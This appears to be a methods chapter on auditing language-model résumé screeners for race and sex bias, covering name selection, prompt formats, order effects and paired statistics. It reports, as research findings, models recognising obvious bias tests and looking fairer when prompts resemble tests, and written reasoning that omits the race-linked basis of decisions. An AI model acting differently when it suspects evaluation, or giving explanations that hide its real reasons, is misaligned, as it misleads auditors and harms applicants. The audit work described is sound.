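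Researchers have used paired testers for jobs too, and Bertrand and Mullainathan list the method's weaknesses. Training can't make two people identical. The testers know what the study is about, which can affect how they act with employers. And because testers are expensive, a study can afford only a few pairs, so one badly matched pair can strongly affect the result. Written applications largely solve these problems, but they show only the employer's first response.

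### Objections to the method

The economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman raised a subtler problem in the early 1990s, and it applies to written applications as well. A résumé leaves out a lot, so employers have to guess at the rest. Suppose they believe that Black and White applicants are equally good on average but that White applicants vary more. Write $x$ for the quality visible on the résumé, $c$ for the quality the job needs, and $\sigma_g$ for the spread of the unseen qualities in group $g$. If those qualities follow a normal distribution, the chance that an applicant is good enough is

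$$P_g = \Phi\left(\frac{x - c}{\sigma_g}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Let the spread be 1 for White applicants and 0.8 for Black applicants. If the résumé is one unit below the bar, the chances are 15.9% and 10.6%. If callbacks follow these chances, the study finds a gap of 5.3 points, even though the employer thinks equally well of both groups on average. With a résumé one unit above the bar, the chances are 84.1% and 89.4%, and the same employer seems to favor Black applicants.

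The economist David Neumark showed in 2012 that researchers can correct for this if their résumés vary in quality, because how much a group varies affects how strongly its callbacks respond to a better résumé. An employer who acts on a belief about how much a racial group varies is still using race. The objection therefore concerns the cause and size of the callback gap, not whether the name made a difference.

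Names may signal class as well as race. An employer who reads "Latoya" may assume a poor background. To check this, Bertrand and Mullainathan looked up what share of babies with each name had mothers who had finished high school. The figure was 61% for the Black women's names in the study, compared with 70% for all Black girls born in Massachusetts in the same years, so the study's names were more common in less educated families. But within each group, the names with less educated mothers did not get fewer callbacks, and if anything got slightly more. If employers mainly cared about class, one would also expect a better address to help Black applicants more than White ones, but it did not. This is decent evidence against a pure class explanation, but nine names per group are too few to rule out a partial one.

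Correspondence tests also measure callbacks rather than hires. Bertrand and Mullainathan concede that they can't convert the callback gap they found into lost jobs or wages, and argue only that fewer interviews should lead to fewer offers. Auditors of screening models have the same difficulty, since a good score is only one step toward being hired.

### When the employer is a model

Testing a model is much cheaper. Gao and colleagues gave each of 14 models 24,024 Black–White pairs, about ten times as many applications per model as Bertrand and Mullainathan sent in total. The cost is often very small. Young and Matthews (2026) paid 66 cents for 3,120 answers from GPT-4.1 mini in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, a medical audit whose methods also suit hiring.

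An auditor can also have a model evaluate both versions of a matched application, either in separate requests or hidden among other applications in a ranking, and compare the results directly. Bertrand and Mullainathan could not send an employer the same résumé twice without arousing suspicion, so they sent different résumés and relied on chance to even out the differences.

Auditing a model directly wastes no recruiter's time on fictitious applicants and requires no deception, but no real employer takes part. In the audit of teaching applications described next, the researchers built their own screening system because, as far as they knew, the school district did not use one.

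### Real or synthetic base profiles

For *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), Gaebler, Goel and colleagues obtained 1,373 teaching applications from a Texas school district through a public records request. They kept the 801 that included both a résumé and a video interview, and used the written materials to make eight versions of each application, one for each combination of four races and two sexes.

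Besides swapping the names, the researchers had to change titles and pronouns and remove any mention of a husband or wife. They replaced each applicant's college with one of three large Texas universities, chosen at random, and then removed the locations of jobs held during college, since these could contradict the new college. Even after redaction, a simple statistical model could predict the original applicant's race and sex quite accurately from what was left. The remaining details can contradict the new name, as when a résumé headed "Greg" lists a women's rugby team. Such contradictions will usually shrink the measured gap and make the language model look fairer than it is.

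Synthetic profiles avoid both this problem and the privacy problem. Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (*Bias in the Tails*, 2026) built 1,073 résumés from an existing set of artificial career histories and the task descriptions in O*NET, the US Labor Department's database of occupations. Each job lists one analytical, one managerial, one technical and one social task. The comparison is tightly controlled, but real applicants don't describe their work in balanced sets of O*NET tasks, and a model may respond differently to the way they do write.

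Bertrand and Mullainathan downloaded real résumés that were at least six months old, removed the names and contact details, and replaced Boston schools and employers with Chicago ones, or the reverse. This is probably the best compromise for an auditor who can get suitable résumés. Whatever the source, the profiles should range from weak to strong, which also helps with Heckman and Siegelman's objection. If all the profiles are excellent, the model may approve them all, and the gap will be zero whatever effect the names have.

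### How many profiles

Repeatedly asking about the same few profiles is no substitute for having more profiles. Young and Matthews wrote six cases of patients in pain and got many answers on each. If the model is unbiased, each case is equally likely to lean toward either group, so all six will lean the same way in 2 of every 64 experiments. The lowest p-value six cases can produce is therefore 0.031 when the case is the unit of analysis. That is too high to remain significant after correcting for the seven comparisons they made, so the six cases could not have revealed even a heavily biased model. Young and Matthews relied mainly on another 50 cases, which clinicians had written.

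A narrow set of profiles can also limit how widely the audit's results apply. If all the profiles are of bookkeepers, the result may hold only for bookkeepers, whether or not the audit finds a gap.

### Choosing the group signal

The most direct option is to state the applicant's race or sex. This makes the signal clear, and nothing else in the application has to change. But applicants rarely state their race on a résumé, and doing so may make the model respond more cautiously. Salinas and colleagues avoided explicit labels partly because GPT-4 often refused to answer when a prompt mentioned someone's race. An audit that uses only explicit labels could therefore miss a gap that appears with subtler signals.

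The best-known example of this involves dialect. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, used 2,019 tweets in African American English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak, and translated versions in standard English. They put each text into a prompt such as "a person who says … tends to be" and measured how probable the model considered various next words, such as "intelligent" or "lazy". For matched texts, the association between a word $x$ and the dialect is the average log ratio of two probabilities:

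$$q(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{P(x \mid v(a_i))}{P(x \mid v(s_i))}$$

Here $a_i$ is the original tweet, $s_i$ is its translation and $v$ is the prompt around them. A positive score means the model links the word more closely to speakers of the dialect.

When Hofmann and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 directly about African Americans, the strongest associations were all positive, such as "brilliant", but they were all negative when only the dialect suggested race. The 12 models tested also tended to match speakers of the dialect with less prestigious jobs, such as cook or guard rather than professor or economist. Training on human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers, seems to have improved only the associations with explicitly stated race. On a scale from −2 to 2, the favorability of those associations rose from 0.22 in GPT-3, which did not have this training,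 to 1.05 in GPT-3.5, which did, while the favorability of the dialect associations rose only from −1.15 to −1.03.

The newest model in that study was GPT-4, and matching a tweet to an occupation is very different from screening a résumé. Later work supports the broader point that the choice of signal can change the result. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, asked three models, including GPT-5.2, for medical, legal and salary advice. They signaled the user's race through a first name, dialect, earlier conversations or an explicit label. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least one signal indicated that the model favored Black users and another that it favored White users, both by more than chance would explain. Relying on a single signal would have contradicted the majority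 result about a third of the time. Names rarely disagreed with the majority, while dialect did so in six of the nine combinations.

Some of this disagreement has little to do with race. Dialect changes the wording of the whole request, and the answers of the model OLMo-2 changed strongly in response to African American English even though it never predicted that the user was Black. The reason may not matter to the person affected, but an auditor who calls the result a race effect needs to rule out a general response to informal writing, as Hofmann and colleagues tried to do by testing Appalachian English and deliberately garbled text.

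Labels can also expose bias. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) reports more bias when the prompt named the dialect than when the person wrote in it. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) reports something similar for Straattaal, a variety of Dutch spoken by people from many ethnic backgrounds. Models linked its words to the names of people with a migration background, especially when the prompt labeled both, and larger, newer models such as GPT-5.1 did so most strongly. Developers may have trained their models to be careful about race but not about dialect labels.

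For a résumé, a name is the natural first choice of signal, because nearly every application has one. Pronouns and titles can reinforce the signal of sex if they agree with the name. Colleges carry the extra meanings discussed earlier. Dialect is more relevant to interview transcripts and chat messages than to résumés. Tonneau and colleagues recommend using several signals that real people give and reporting each result separately. This is better than averaging the results, because opposite gaps would cancel out.

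### Choosing and checking the names

If an audit uses one name per group, any effect specific to that name looks like an effect of race or sex. In the 2004 experiment, résumés with the name Ebony got callbacks 9.6% of the time and those with the name Emily 7.9%, so a study using only those two names would have found that employers preferred Black women. A study using only Aisha (2.2%) and Kristen (13.1%) would have found a gap of nearly 11 points in the other direction. Each woman's name appeared on only about 200 résumés, so chance explains some of the variation, but the differences among the Black women's names were larger than chance alone would easily produce.

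Recent audits have used more names, from various sources:

| Audit | Base profiles | Names | Source of the first names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bertrand and Mullainathan | Altered real résumés | 9 first names per race and sex; 14 surnames in all | Massachusetts birth records, then a survey in Chicago |
| Salinas and colleagues | None; short requests for advice | 40 first names in all; one surname per race | A published survey of how Americans perceive names |
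| Gaebler and colleagues | 801 real applications | 20 full names per race and sex | North Carolina voter file |
| Nghiem and colleagues | 1,073 synthetic résumés | 40 first names per race and sex; census surnames | Lists based on voter and mortgage records |

A simple check is to calculate the result for each name separately. Salinas and colleagues did this and found worse outcomes across the Black-associated names generally, not just for a few outliers. An auditor can also recalculate the gap leaving out one name at a time. If the gap disappears without Aisha, for example, that name probably caused it.

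The same problem can arise with surnames, where it is easier to miss. Salinas and colleagues gave all their Black characters the surname Washington and all their White characters the surname Becker, after dropping "Denzel Washington" because of the actor. If GPT-4 responds unusually to "Washington", this affects every Black applicant equally, and comparing first names won't reveal it. Using several surnames for each race would reveal it. Nghiem and colleagues gave the men and women of each race the same surnames, so that a difference between surnames could not be mistaken for a difference between the sexes.

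Reusing a list of names from an older study can make an audit's results misleading. Bertrand and Mullainathan chose names that were distinctive among babies born between 1974 and 1979, who are now about 50. On a recent graduate's résumé, such a name may suggest the wrong age. The names are also well known, and a model may have learned them partly from articles about discrimination. Finally, a gap measured with distinctive names may not apply to the many Black applicants whose names suggest no particular race.

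Finally, the auditor has to check that the names signal the intended race and sex. Bertrand and Mullainathan asked 30 people in Chicago about each name and dropped Maurice and Jerome, which were distinctively Black in the birth records but not to many of the people they asked. When auditing a language model, the auditor can ask the model itself, preferably in a separate request so that the question doesn't influence the score. Gaebler and colleagues found that most models identified the intended race and sex more than 90% of the time, but Tonneau and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 identified only 9% to 36% of users with Black names as Black, depending on the list of names. The results probably differ partly because Tonneau and colleagues used first names alone and allowed the model to answer "unknown", while Gaebler and colleagues used full names.

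When a model fails to identify the group a name signals, the measured gap usually shrinks. Suppose a model would approve applicants 6 percentage points less often when it identifies them as Black, but it identifies only a third of the Black names. If it treats the rest like White names, the audit finds a gap of 2 points. Still, a failed check doesn't prove that the names had no effect, since OLMo-2 reacted to dialect without identifying anyone as Black.

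### A small worked example

Take the bookkeeper's résumé as the base profile and remove her name. The auditor wants to compare two races and two sexes, with five names in each of the four cells:

$$1 \text{ profile} \times 2 \text{ races} \times 2 \text{ sexes} \times 5 \text{ names} = 20 \text{ applications}$$

To compare races, the auditor pairs the first White woman's name with the first Black woman's name, the second with the second, and so on, then does the same for the men. This gives 10 matched pairs. Pairing women with men of the same race gives another 10 from the same 20 applications. All 20 applications describe the same bookkeeper, so 100 different profiles would require 2,000 applications, and asking the model about each one three times would take 6,000 requests.

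Now suppose that, across the 100 profiles, the model approves 60% of the applications under each White woman's name and under four of the five Black women's names, but 35% under the fifth. The average for Black women is $(4 \times 60\% + 35\%)/5 = 55\%$, so the audit reports a callback gap of 5 points among women. The whole gap comes from one name, so the auditor should find out what is unusual about that name and test more names before concluding that the model treats Black women worse.

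## Putting the applications to the model

Once the matched applications are ready, the auditor has to decide how to ask the model about them. An auditor who can use the employer's system should copy its settings. An outsider has to guess them, and a wrong guess can change the size, and sometimes the direction, of the callback gap.

### The form of the question

A yes-or-no question is closest to a real screening decision, and its answers convert directly into selection rates. But it misses any preference too weak to change the answer, which is a serious problem if the model approves nearly everyone. In the simplest prompts that Karvonen and Marks used, four open models accepted between 86% and 95% of the résumés. Asking for a rating picks up weaker preferences, but the auditor needs to know the employer's cut-off to tell whether they would change a decision.

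A third option is to make the model choose between candidates. In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) gave 22 models a job description and two résumés, one under a man's name and one under a woman's, and asked who was better qualified. He then swapped the names and asked again. The models picked the woman 56.9% of the time, and all 22 picked the woman more often than the man. When the models rated the same résumés one at a time, women scored higher by less than a tenth of a standard deviation, and no single model showed a significant difference.

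These two results are compatible. Rozado's paired résumés were about equally good, so a very slight preference was often enough to decide between them. Comparing résumés side by side is therefore a sensitive way to find a preference, but it will exaggerate how many decisions that preference changes among a normal mix of strong and weak applicants.

The result may also depend on whether being chosen helps or harms the person. In a second experiment, Rozado (2026), in *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, found that 20 models chose the woman 56.4% of the time when the choice meant something good, such as a promotion or a tenancy, but 48.7% when it meant something bad, such as a layoff or an eviction. The documents differed between the two sets of scenarios, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of wording. Still, an employer that asks a model whom to reject could get a different gender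 gap from one that asks whom to interview.

Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, ran ten published or purpose-built tests of gender bias on the same ten models. The models mostly favored women in tests that forced a decision, but tended to follow traditional stereotypes in tests that let them write freely. Two well-known tests with direct questions about stereotypes found almost no bias, because the models nearly always answered "unknown" or "equal". One model, Claude Sonnet 4, refused to choose between equal job candidates. The tests agreed no better than chance on which models were more biased, although with so few models the study could have detected only strong agreement. An employer therefore shouldn't rely on one test to pick the "least biased" product.

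### Order, temperature and reasoning

Any format that shows several applicants at once has to list them in some order. In Rozado's hiring experiment, the models chose the first-listed candidate 63.5% of the time, a stronger effect than their preference for women. Labels also matter a little, since the models chose A 52.3% of the time when he replaced the names with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B". *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* (2026) separates the effects of position and label by shuffling the résumés and their labels independently.

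In *Fragile Preferences*, Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025) tested three small models that are now old and found that they tended to favor the first résumé when all the candidates were strong and a later one when all were weak. Longer lists may make position bias worse. In *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026), models' answers shifted further toward the start of the list as the number of options grew, though the options were not job applicants.

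The usual remedy is to show every combination in each order, so that no group benefits from its place in the list during the audit. Applicants can still be affected by order when the model is in use. If the employer's software lists people alphabetically, those with surnames early in the alphabet may keep an advantage, and surnames are not spread evenly across ethnic groups.

At temperature 0, the effect of order can hide a model's preference between names. Suppose, adapting an example from Yin and colleagues, that a résumé is worth 5.0 to a model under a man's name and 5.1 under a woman's, and that whichever comes first gains 0.2. At temperature 0 the first résumé always wins, so over both orders the man and the woman win equally often and the audit finds no preference between them. Now suppose that a higher temperature adds a random amount between −0.4 and 0.4 to the first résumé's value.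 The woman then wins 87.5% of the time when listed first and 37.5% when listed second, or 62.5% overall.

Auditors like temperature 0 because the results are easier to reproduce. But asking the same question repeatedly at that setting yields little new information, so Guey and colleagues used their repeats only to check stability. The best choice is the temperature the product uses. If the auditor doesn't know what that is, trying both 0 and 1 makes sense.

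The auditor must also decide whether to let the model write out intermediate steps before it answers, known as reasoning. Reasoning costs more and can change the result unpredictably. Rozado found no consistent link between reasoning and the preference for women, but two other experiments described below found smaller gaps when the model reasoned.

### Rating and ranking requests for aid

*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) tested whether the format alone can reverse a gap. Lukk wrote 75 appeals for help with medical bills, rent or education, and made 600 versions by giving each appeal male and female White, Black, Hispanic and Asian names. Fourteen models rated the priority of single appeals from 1 to 5, ranked small groups of appeals, and divided $10,000 among the claimants in each group.

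In the ratings, Black claimants scored 0.09 points higher than White ones, Hispanic claimants 0.06 higher and Asian claimants 0.05 higher. In the rankings, Asian claimants placed 0.067 positions below White ones and Hispanic claimants 0.044 below, while Black claimants showed no clear difference. These effects are tiny. A gap of 0.067 positions is like losing one place in every 15 rankings. The reversal between formats is also limited, because only Asian claimants show a statistically significant difference in both, and the interval for their rating advantage starts barely above zero.

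In the money task, when the appeals in a group were identical except for names that suggested different races, the typical model gave everyone the same amount every time. When the claimants' circumstances also differed, equal splits fell to 2%, and the average racial gap rose from $36 to $121. Lukk suggests that models may recognize the identical appeals as a bias test, but he also accepts the more charitable explanation that equal shares are the right answer to equal claims. Part of the increase in the gap may be noise, because he averaged the absolute size of each model's gap, which random variation always pushes up, and the amounts vary far more when the appeals differ.

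Lukk's ranking prompt gave models no valid way to declare a tie. Some models ranked identical appeals as tied anyway, and he excluded those answers as invalid. Counting them as differences of zero barely changed his results.

### The same test in hiring, lending and triage

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) looked for this reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage (sorting emergency patients by urgency). They sent 40,726 requests to five recent models: Claude Sonnet 5, Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each domain, they combined 12 base profiles with the 40 names Lukk had used, which gave 480 applications. The models rated each application from 1 to 5, gave a yes-or-no decision, and ranked applications in bundles of four.

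Some bundles were transparent, with one profile repeated under four names of different races. Others were disguised. To build disguised bundles, the auditor takes four profiles of clearly different quality and gives each a name of a different race. Further bundles rotate the races, so that every race appears equally often at each quality level and in each place on the list. A set of four prompts could look like this:

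| Prompt | Listed first | Listed second | Listed third | Listed fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | White, strongest | Black, good | Hispanic, fair | Asian, weakest |
| 2 | Black, fair | White, weakest | Asian, strongest | Hispanic, good |
| 3 | Hispanic, weakest | Asian, fair | White, good | Black, strongest |
| 4 | Asian, good | Hispanic, strongest | Black, weakest | White, fair |

The auditor then averages each race's rank over all the prompts. If a model ranks on quality alone, each race comes first, second, third and fourth once, for an average of 2.5. Suppose that in the first prompt the model puts the good Black applicant below the fair Hispanic one. The Black average becomes $(3+3+1+4)/4 = 2.75$ and the Hispanic average 2.25. One swap doesn't prove that the names matter, but if the same difference persists over hundreds of bundles, the names must be causing it. As a check, Vohra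 and Ravikiran also built placebo bundles, which have the same structure but take all four names from one race and sex. The names are assigned to made-up groups, and any gap between those groups is an error.

The models ranked all four applicants equally in every transparent bundle. The prompt allowed ties, and a tie is the correct answer for identical applications, so a model with a slight racial preference could give it as readily as a model with none. The ties are therefore not evidence of fairness. The models also tied every bundle in which the applicants differed only in a hobby or neighborhood, so the ties were not specific to race and are not evidence that the models were hiding a preference. The models never tied the disguised bundles, so all the ranking results come from those.

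Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties because they expected a model forced to rank identical applications to rank them only by position. That may be too pessimistic, since rotating the order in which the applications are presented cancels the effect of position and leaves any preference between names. Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge that forcing a ranking may have partly caused the reversal in Lukk's study.

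They planned 36 comparisons, testing each of three minority groups against White applicants, and women against men, in three domains and three formats. About two would look significant by chance, and after they corrected for the number of comparisons, none of the 36 was significant. Their main test was whether the Black–White difference in hiring changed direction between rating and ranking. They found no reversal, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out one as large as Lukk reported.

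In hiring, Black applicants were rated 0.047 points higher than White ones, about half of Lukk's figure and just distinguishable from zero before the correction. The yes-or-no decisions differed by only 0.2 percentage points. The ranking estimate was too imprecise to support much of a conclusion, so Vohra and Ravikiran added 12,000 ranked hiring applications and ran an equivalence test, which checks whether an effect is smaller than a chosen size. This ruled out a penalty of more than 0.052 positions. But the test compared Black with White applicants, and Lukk's 0.067-position penalty was for Asian claimants, so it doesn't exclude the effect he found. In lending and triage, the smallest penalties the study could reliably detect were 0.132 and 0.232 positions. In a check with artificially planted gaps, the study also recovered large gaps well, but not ones as small as those in dispute.

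Being listed first gave an advantage of 0.11 positions, which was easier to detect than the demographic differences. In standardized units, this advantage was about twice the largest demographic difference, though chance could explain that gap.

One of the study's side tests reworded the rating prompt on a subset of applications in which Black names happened to be on weaker applications. This made Black applicants appear to lose 0.32 points, but the effect of the new wording on the same applications was 0.01 points. An auditor who tests only a subset should check that every group still has the same profiles.

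### Whether models recognize the test

Vohra and Ravikiran also showed each model its own earlier request in a fresh session and asked what the request was for. When given five possible answers, the models chose "a test of fairness or demographic bias" for every transparent bundle and 70% of the disguised ones. But they also chose it for 74% of the placebo bundles, which contained no racial difference, so offering that answer evidently prompted the models to choose it. When asked to answer in their own words, they described 89% of transparent bundles and only 2% of disguised ones as fairness or bias tests.

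The disguise therefore seems to work, but Vohra and Ravikiran scored these answers by keyword and did not validate the method independently. A model's later description of a request is also only indirect evidence of what influenced its original answer. In *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, Gao and Kreiss (2025) found that models used more gender-neutral pronouns when prompts were made to look more like gender-bias tests. An obvious audit may therefore make a model look better than it is.

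Vohra and Ravikiran list several limits of their study. Names were the only signal of race and sex, there were only 12 synthetic profiles per domain, and the five models tested can't represent all models. The prompts were very short and run at temperature 0, with reasoning off wherever the provider allowed it. When they turned reasoning on for two models, the rating advantage for Black applicants in hiring shrank from 0.075 to 0.009 points, so a product that uses reasoning may show an even smaller advantage. They warn against treating their results as certification that the models are fair.

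### Adding the employer's context

Karvonen and Marks changed the part of the prompt that Vohra and Ravikiran kept short. They added names and pronouns to 111 real information-technology résumés and asked models whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate. When the prompt contained little else, the racial gap in four open models stayed below about 2 percentage points.

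They then added a company's name, the job's location and text about the company's culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, Mistral Small's gap grew from 2 to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Across the experiments, gaps averaged over the four instructions reached 12 points. The gaps always favored Black over White candidates and women over men.

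Another addition was a selective hiring rule. The model was told that more than 200 people had applied, that only 10 could get interviews and that it should accept roughly the top 10%. Having the models write a sentence or two of reasoning before answering removed the racial gap that Meta's details had produced, but adding the selective rule brought it back.

Karvonen and Marks deleted the language about diversity from Meta's page to see whether it was causing the gaps, but the gaps persisted. Another possible explanation is that the longer prompts made the models stricter. Mistral Small accepted 87% of candidates with the simple prompt and 40% with the realistic one, which probably left many more résumés near the borderline, where a slight preference can change the answer. Strictness can't fully explain the gaps, though, because Gemma-3 27B still accepted 83% with the realistic prompt and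 developed a gap too.

Karvonen and Marks's college test also used Meta's details, but it signaled race through an alumni network instead of a name. The paired colleges were in the same cities and had roughly similar standing, and the models favored candidates linked to the historically Black ones. Across this test and a selective one with General Motors' details, gaps reached 7.6 points. Suppressing the models' internal representation of race reduced the college gap, which suggests that prestige alone did not cause it.

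None of this was visible in the models' written reasoning. Karvonen and Marks searched it by keyword and had GPT-4o review it, and found no mention of race or sex as a reason. They looked especially closely at 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's race or sex. In one case, it accepted "Tamika Williams" because her military and government experience was transferable, but rejected "Todd Baker", who had the same résumé, partly because his experience was mainly in the military and government.

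*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) followed up with seven models that reasoned before answering, using résumés from the same source. It found gaps of about 3 to 5 points, again in favor of women and of candidates with Black-sounding names. The models mostly didn't mention gender or race, but Grok 4.1 Fast brought up one race-related factor in 67.5% of its answers, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. A model's explanations can reveal that it considered race, but they can't rule that out.

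Karvonen and Marks's prompts fell short of realism mainly because they lacked detailed job descriptions. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes earlier work in which ChatGPT's assessments of candidates followed the gendered language of job advertisements, so using a real advertisement could shift the gap between groups in either direction.

### Why the two studies differ

Vohra and Ravikiran found almost no effect of names on yes-or-no hiring decisions, while Karvonen and Marks found effects of up to 12 points. The most obvious difference between the studies is the prompt. Vohra and Ravikiran used a prompt of four short sentences, and Karvonen and Marks also found little effect when they used a similarly bare prompt.

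The applications are a second likely reason. Vohra and Ravikiran's models shortlisted 56% of applications, but the uncertainty around the 0.2-point difference is so small that each model must have given most profiles the same answer under nearly every name. There were only 12 hiring profiles, and perhaps few were close enough to the borderline for a name to change the answer. Karvonen and Marks had 111 résumés and a rule that set a higher standard for selection, and they reinforced the names with pronouns.

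The models also differ in age by a year or more, and developers may have reduced the bias in that time. Reasoning probably doesn't explain the different results, since the largest gaps in Karvonen and Marks's yes-or-no tests appeared without it, and Vohra and Ravikiran also mostly turned it off.

The small rating advantage that Vohra and Ravikiran measured for Black applicants is in the same direction as the larger gaps in the other study. I would not conclude that the newer models are free of the preference, because a weak preference could stay hidden in short prompts and appear when the hiring rule is selective. Testing this would require running the newer models on Karvonen and Marks's résumés and adding the company details and the selective rule one at a time.

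### A minimum set of tests

*Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) put three different hiring questions to models about identical résumés and concluded that an auditor needs several probes. For a screening model, the following is a reasonable minimum:

1. Test applications one at a time in the format the product uses. If that is unknown, ask for both a yes-or-no decision and a rating.
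2. If the product compares applicants, rank disguised bundles as well, with the order rotated, ties allowed and some placebo bundles as a check.
3. Run each format with a bare prompt and with the fullest workplace prompt available, including the job description, the company text and any instruction against bias. Set the hiring rule so that the model approves about as many applicants as the employer does.
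4. Use the product's temperature and reasoning setting. If they are unknown, try temperatures of 0 and 1, and reasoning on and off, on a subset in which every group has the same profiles.
5. Repeat the workplace prompt without names but with another signal, such as a college.

The earlier example combined 100 base profiles with 20 names to produce 2,000 applications. Testing each one in two formats with two prompts takes 8,000 requests, before any rankings or repeats. Rankings also need a lot of data. Vohra and Ravikiran needed 750 hiring bundles, each ranked by all five models, to rule out a penalty of 0.052 positions.

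## Calculating the gap and its uncertainty

Once the model has answered, the auditor has to turn the answers into a callback gap and work out how much of it could be chance. Gao and colleagues published enough counts to do this by hand. They asked GPT-3.5 for a yes or no on 24,024 matched pairs, each with one distinctively White and one distinctively Black name:

| | Black-named version advanced | Black-named version rejected |
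|---|---|---|
| White-named version advanced | about 21,200 | 953 |
| White-named version rejected | 443 | about 1,500 |

The two rounded counts follow from the model's overall approval rate of 91%.

### From the counts to a gap

Let $n$ be the number of pairs and $a$ the number in which the model advanced both versions. Let $b$ be the number in which it advanced only the White-named version and $c$ the number in which it advanced only the Black-named one. The callback gap is the difference between the two selection rates:

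$$\Delta = \frac{a+b}{n} - \frac{a+c}{n} = \frac{b-c}{n} = \frac{953-443}{24{,}024} = \frac{510}{24{,}024} = 2.12 \text{ points}$$

The $a$ cancels out because a pair whose two versions get the same answer adds equally to both selection rates. The whole gap therefore comes from the 1,396 discordant pairs, and the other pairs affect it only by counting toward $n$. For example, with the same 510 extra approvals in 2,400 pairs, the gap would be 21 points.

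McNemar's test checks whether the discordant pairs split more unevenly than coin flips would. If the names made no difference, about 698 pairs should go each way, give or take 19 or so. The observed 953 is almost 14 standard deviations above that. The usual statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(510-1)^2}{1{,}396} \approx 186$$

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time.

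The 1 that Gao and colleagues subtract is called a continuity correction. It makes little difference here, but it can matter in a small audit. Suppose 14 discordant pairs favor White names and 5 favor Black names. The p-value, the probability of a split at least this uneven if names made no difference, is 0.066 with the correction and 0.039 without it, so the result is significant at the customary 0.05 threshold only without the correction. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared versions of the test in 9,595 scenarios with up to 100 pairs. The corrected test's false alarm rate averaged only about 2%, against a target of 5%, and it missed more real differences as a result. They prefer a "mid-p" version, which counts only half the probability of the exact split observed and gives 0.041 in this example.

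A test result doesn't show how large the gap might be. For that the auditor needs the standard error, which measures how much the estimate would typically vary between repeated audits:

$$SE = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} \approx 0.155 \text{ points}$$

Going 1.96 standard errors either side of 2.12 gives a 95% interval of 1.82 to 2.43 points.

An auditor who treated the paired applications as two separate samples would get a standard error of about 0.26 points, and would need nearly three times as many applications to match the precision of a paired analysis. This mistake can also make results look inconsistent. Arcuschin and colleagues reported 52 biases, but the 95% intervals for 17 of them included zero. They calculated those intervals with a method designed for separate groups, which probably explains some of the inconsistency.

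### Repeated postings and names

The formula for the standard error assumes that the pairs are independent, but Gao and colleagues used each of 6,006 job postings for four pairs. If something in a posting makes the model favor White names, it may do so in all four pairs, and the auditor then learns less from them than from four pairs with different postings. If a posting's four pairs always gave the same result, the audit would effectively have only 6,006 observations, and the true standard error would be twice what the formula gives.

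Clustered standard errors allow for this. Score each pair $d_i$ as 1 if the model advanced only the White-named version, −1 if it advanced only the Black-named one and 0 otherwise. Then add up the deviations within each posting $g$ before squaring:

$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_g \Big(\sum_{i \in g} (d_i - \Delta)\Big)^2}$$

When pairs from one posting lean the same way, their deviations add up instead of canceling, and the standard error grows.

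A cluster bootstrap does the same job by simulation. Gao and colleagues drew 6,006 postings at random from their own list, allowing repeats and keeping each posting's four pairs together, and recalculated the gap. They did this 2,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results ran from 1.82 to 2.43 points. This matches the simple interval, so clustering by posting made almost no difference here. But *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) found that clustering tripled the standard error on a reading test that asks several questions about each passage. Miller also warns against counting repeated answers to one question as separate observations, so an auditor who runs each application five times should average the five answers first.

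Resampling the postings does nothing about the names, which Gao and colleagues also reused. Their interval describes the names on their lists, and an interval for Black and White names in general could be wider. NIST's *New Report* (2026), from the US government's standards institute, makes the same distinction for AI tests generally, between performance on the questions in a test and performance on the larger population of similar questions. It suggests mixed models, which include random effects. For an audit that collects ratings, a simple version is

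$$y_{ij} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 W_j + u_j + v_i + e_{ij}$$

$y_{ij}$ is the rating of profile $i$ under name $j$, and $W_j$ is 1 for a White name and 0 for a Black one, so $\beta_1$ is the gap. The random effects $u_j$ and $v_i$ are how far name $j$ and profile $i$ score above or below what the rest of the model predicts, and $e_{ij}$ is leftover noise. The model treats the name effects as draws from a normal distribution and estimates their spread, $\sigma_u$. For yes-or-no answers, the same terms predict the log odds of approval.

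With $k$ names per group, differences between names add $2\sigma_u^2/k$ to the variance of the gap. If approval rates for names of the same race have a standard deviation of 2 points ($\sigma_u = 2$), an audit with five names per group has a standard error of at least 1.3 points, however many profiles it uses. With 40 names per group, the minimum falls to 0.45 points.

In Vohra and Ravikiran's audit, the names barely differed, and leaving out any one of the 40 changed no main result by more than 0.02 standard deviations. But each name belongs to only one race, so it can be hard to separate a race effect from differences between names in a mixed model. When they added four times as many ranked applications, their mixed model attributed the variation to names and the interval became five times wider, so they used clustered standard errors instead.

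### The detection floor

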